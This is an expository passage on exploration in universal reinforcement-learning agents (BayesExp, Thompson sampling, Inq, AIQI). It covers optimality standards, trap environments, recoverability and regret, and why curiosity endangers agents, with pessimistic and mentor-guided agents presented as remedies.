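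The threshold falls toward zero over time, so BayesExp eventually investigates even small uncertainties. But if its prior has finite entropy, it can gain only a finite amount of information. For example, if 100 bits remain to be learned and the threshold stays at 0.1 bits, we should expect at most 1,000 periods of exploration. BayesExp meets the weak standard in any countable class of environments, provided the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

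Thompson sampling explores without explicitly measuring information. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a whole effective horizon, and then draws again. If the environment predicts more reward than the agent can get, the lower rewards count as evidence against that environment. If it predicts too little, following its best policy may teach the agent nothing. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent will eventually draw it or one with a similarly good policy.

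In the first section's example, an agent with a weight of 1/8 on the better hypothesis never tried the right lever. Under Thompson sampling, it would draw that hypothesis one time in eight, and the chance of missing it in 50 draws is about one in 800. But if the hypothesis is false, an agent that draws it pulls a worthless lever for a whole horizon, while a Bayes-optimal agent would have stopped after one pull. With γ = 0.9, a horizon that contains 99 percent of the agent's discounted future is 44 steps long.

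Leike proved that, under any discounting, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class, meaning that its expected shortfall goes to zero. Thompson sampling does not meet the strong standard in general, because it still sometimes acts on a false hypothesis for a whole horizon, though less and less often.

Exploring this much can lose more reward than it gains, by the agent's own estimate. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.95, exactly one of a thousand others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With γ = 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent chooses the 0.95 lever. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers on average before it finds the best one.

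Inq, the agent in Cohen and colleagues' 2019 paper, meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, as long as its effective horizon stays bounded. It considers expeditions of every length, and the more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take a step of it. It decides at random at each step whether to continue, instead of committing in advance to the whole expedition. A long expedition therefore always has some chance of being completed but lowers the agent's value very little.

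### An agent without a model of the world

All these agents use explicit models of their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, which has no such model. AIQI directly predicts the discounted reward that would follow from taking each available action and then carrying on as usual. Its hypotheses are rules for making these predictions, and it learns from past actions whose rewards have all come in. It usually picks the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small fixed probability it picks one at random.

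Kim and Lee prove that, for any ε above zero, AIQI can be set up so that its shortfall eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, their theorem allows a random choice on at most one step in ten thousand. The exploration rate never falls, which is one reason the shortfall need not reach zero.

The main assumption, called a grain of truth, is that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct probabilities for the rewards that follow its actions. Those probabilities depend on how AIQI will behave later. Reflective oracles provide one class of hypotheses that satisfies this condition. Kim and Lee also use their method to prove a similar result for a version of Self-AIXI with random exploration, without the strong assumptions of the original proof.

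AIXI can learn to act optimally from a history that another agent generated, if any policy can. AIQI may instead learn which actions were best given how the other agent behaved afterward.

| Agent | Proven result | Class of environments | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Fails both standards | All computable | None |
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Weakly optimal | Deterministic and computable | Geometric discounting |
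| BayesExp | Weakly optimal | Any countable class | Horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | Optimal in mean | Any countable class | None |
| Inq | Strongly optimal | All computable | Bounded horizon |
| AIQI | Strongly optimal to within ε | Any class for which it has a grain of truth | Geometric or faster discounting |

### Two doors and a hallway

All these results measure the shortfall starting from the agent's present situation. Suppose an agent stands in a hallway where every step gives a reward of 0.6. One of two doors leads to a room where every step gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to a room where no step gives any reward. Neither room has a way out, and nothing the agent can observe in the hallway shows which door is which.

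| Policy | Reward over a million steps if the left door is good | If the right door is good | Asymptotically optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hallway | 600,000 | 600,000 | No |
| Go left at once | 1,000,000 | 0 | Yes |
| Go right at once | 0 | 1,000,000 | Yes |

An agent that has gone through the wrong door gets nothing, but no policy could get more from there, so its shortfall is zero. An agent that stays in the hallway always falls short by 0.4, so it fails every standard. To succeed, an agent must eventually open a door. Its history in the hallway is the same in both worlds. It therefore has the same probability of choosing the left door in both, so in at least one of them its chance of ending up in the trap is one half or more.

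A Bayes-optimal agent that considers both worlds equally likely stays where it is, because opening a door is worth only 0.5 on average. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one of the two worlds and immediately walks through a door. As Leike puts it, in a formulation suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, the agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter had already noted that an agent stuck in a "hell" counts as optimal under their definitions. This seemed unavoidable to them if environments can contain traps.

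### When mistakes can be undone

Regret is a stricter measure, because it counts the reward the agent lost through its early mistakes. It is the highest expected total of undiscounted reward that any policy could achieve over the first m steps, minus the agent's own expected total. If regret grows more slowly than m, the average loss per step goes to zero. No agent can guarantee this in the hallway, since even staying there loses 0.4 per step.

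Leike's recoverability condition makes such a guarantee possible. Compare an agent that has followed the best policy from the start with one that follows another policy until step t and then switches to the best one. An environment is recoverable if, for every such earlier policy, the difference between the two agents' expected values from step t on goes to zero as t grows. The hallway is not recoverable, because an agent can expect a value of 1 after going through the right door but only 0 after going through the wrong one.

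In a recoverable environment, asymptotic optimality in mean leads to low regret in three steps:

1. Asymptotic optimality means that the agent eventually does about as well as possible from its present situation.
2. Recoverability means that its present situation is eventually about as good as if it had acted optimally all along. From then on, its expected discounted reward is close to that of any rival.
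3. If the discount factors are positive and never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than time, small differences in discounted reward add up to a small average difference in undiscounted reward.

Suppose that from step 10,000 on, the agent's expected discounted reward is within 0.01 of the best policy's, and that at step one million, 99 percent of the remaining discount weight falls on the next 4,626 steps. Leike's bound then limits the agent's regret over the first million steps to about 24,600, or 0.025 per step. Under the same conditions on the discounting, Thompson sampling's average regret goes to zero in every recoverable environment in its class.

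Recoverability depends on the discounting as well as on the world. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step, except that a wrong turn always leads to ten steps without reward. With γ = 0.99, a wrong turn reduces the agent's value by 9.6 percent whenever it happens, so the world is not recoverable, even though the agent always returns to full reward. With the factors γ_k = e^(−√k)/√k, the agent looks further ahead as it ages, and after a million steps the same wrong turn reduces its value by only 0.5 percent.

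### Why curiosity is dangerous

In the hallway example, one of the doors did lead to something better, but Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that the mere possibility of something better endangers a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. They assume that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever. Under that assumption, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Inaccessible roughly means that the agent eventually has no recognizable opportunity to bring the event about with more than a negligible chance.

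The event here is the agent's destruction. An agent that can no longer reach any state in which it is destroyed has presumably lost much of its power to act, so the paper calls it incapacitated.

The proof shows that the agent must try every finite computable plan infinitely many times in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If it tried a plan only seven times in such a situation, its history would also fit a computable environment in which the eighth attempt leads to maximal rewards forever. The agent would not be optimal in that environment, so it has to try an eighth time, and the same argument applies to every later attempt. If a plan has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 percent and approaches zero as the attempts continue.

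A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents if the opportunities make up a lasting share of all steps. Neither theorem gives a time for the destruction. Cohen and colleagues add that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even if the true environment offers maximal rewards.

If one of two available actions is always fatal, and AIQI chooses between them at random on one step in 10,000, it survives for at most 20,000 steps on average.

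Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. They likewise consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great. But that judgment depends on AIXI's prior, which may be wrong about which actions are dangerous.

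### Pessimism and mentors

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a more cautious agent, which considers a set of world models and maximizes its expected reward under the worst of them. A larger set makes it more cautious. In the hallway, this agent stays put if its set includes both worlds, because the worst case behind either door is 0.

Under an assumption about its class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to 1 as its designers choose, avoid causing unprecedented events. The designers don't have to list the events they fear. Since pessimism discourages exploration, the agent sometimes lets a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe, choose its action. It does this less and less often, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's.

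Mentee, the agent in Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper, has a similar guarantee without pessimism. It explores only by deferring to a mentor, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's behavior. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that its effective horizon is bounded. When Mentee acts on its own, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs, so bad generalization can still lead it into a trap.

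Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than BayesExp, Thompson sampling, Inq and the mentor itself. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The test shows how useful the mentor's knowledge was, but only Mentee had access to it.

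They also describe a result by Vanessa Kosoy for worlds with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor do so. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret stays finite. This approach doesn't work in worlds where the agent may never be in the same state twice.

### Watching and trying

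A method that only watches swans can give the wrong answer a million times and still settle on the right one, because its errors don't stop the next swan from appearing. The question facing the agent in the hallway is much easier than any question about all swans, since a single look behind either door would answer it with certainty. But the agent can look only by going through a door, and if it chooses the wrong one, it learns the answer too late to use it.

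The agent can't safely test whether mistakes can be undone. Each recovery shows only that one mistake was reversible. If the agent falls into a trap, no finite number of failed attempts to leave proves that it will never get out.

If a mentor goes through a door while the agent watches, the agent can learn by observation instead of taking the risk itself. The mentor must then either take that risk or already know which door is safe.
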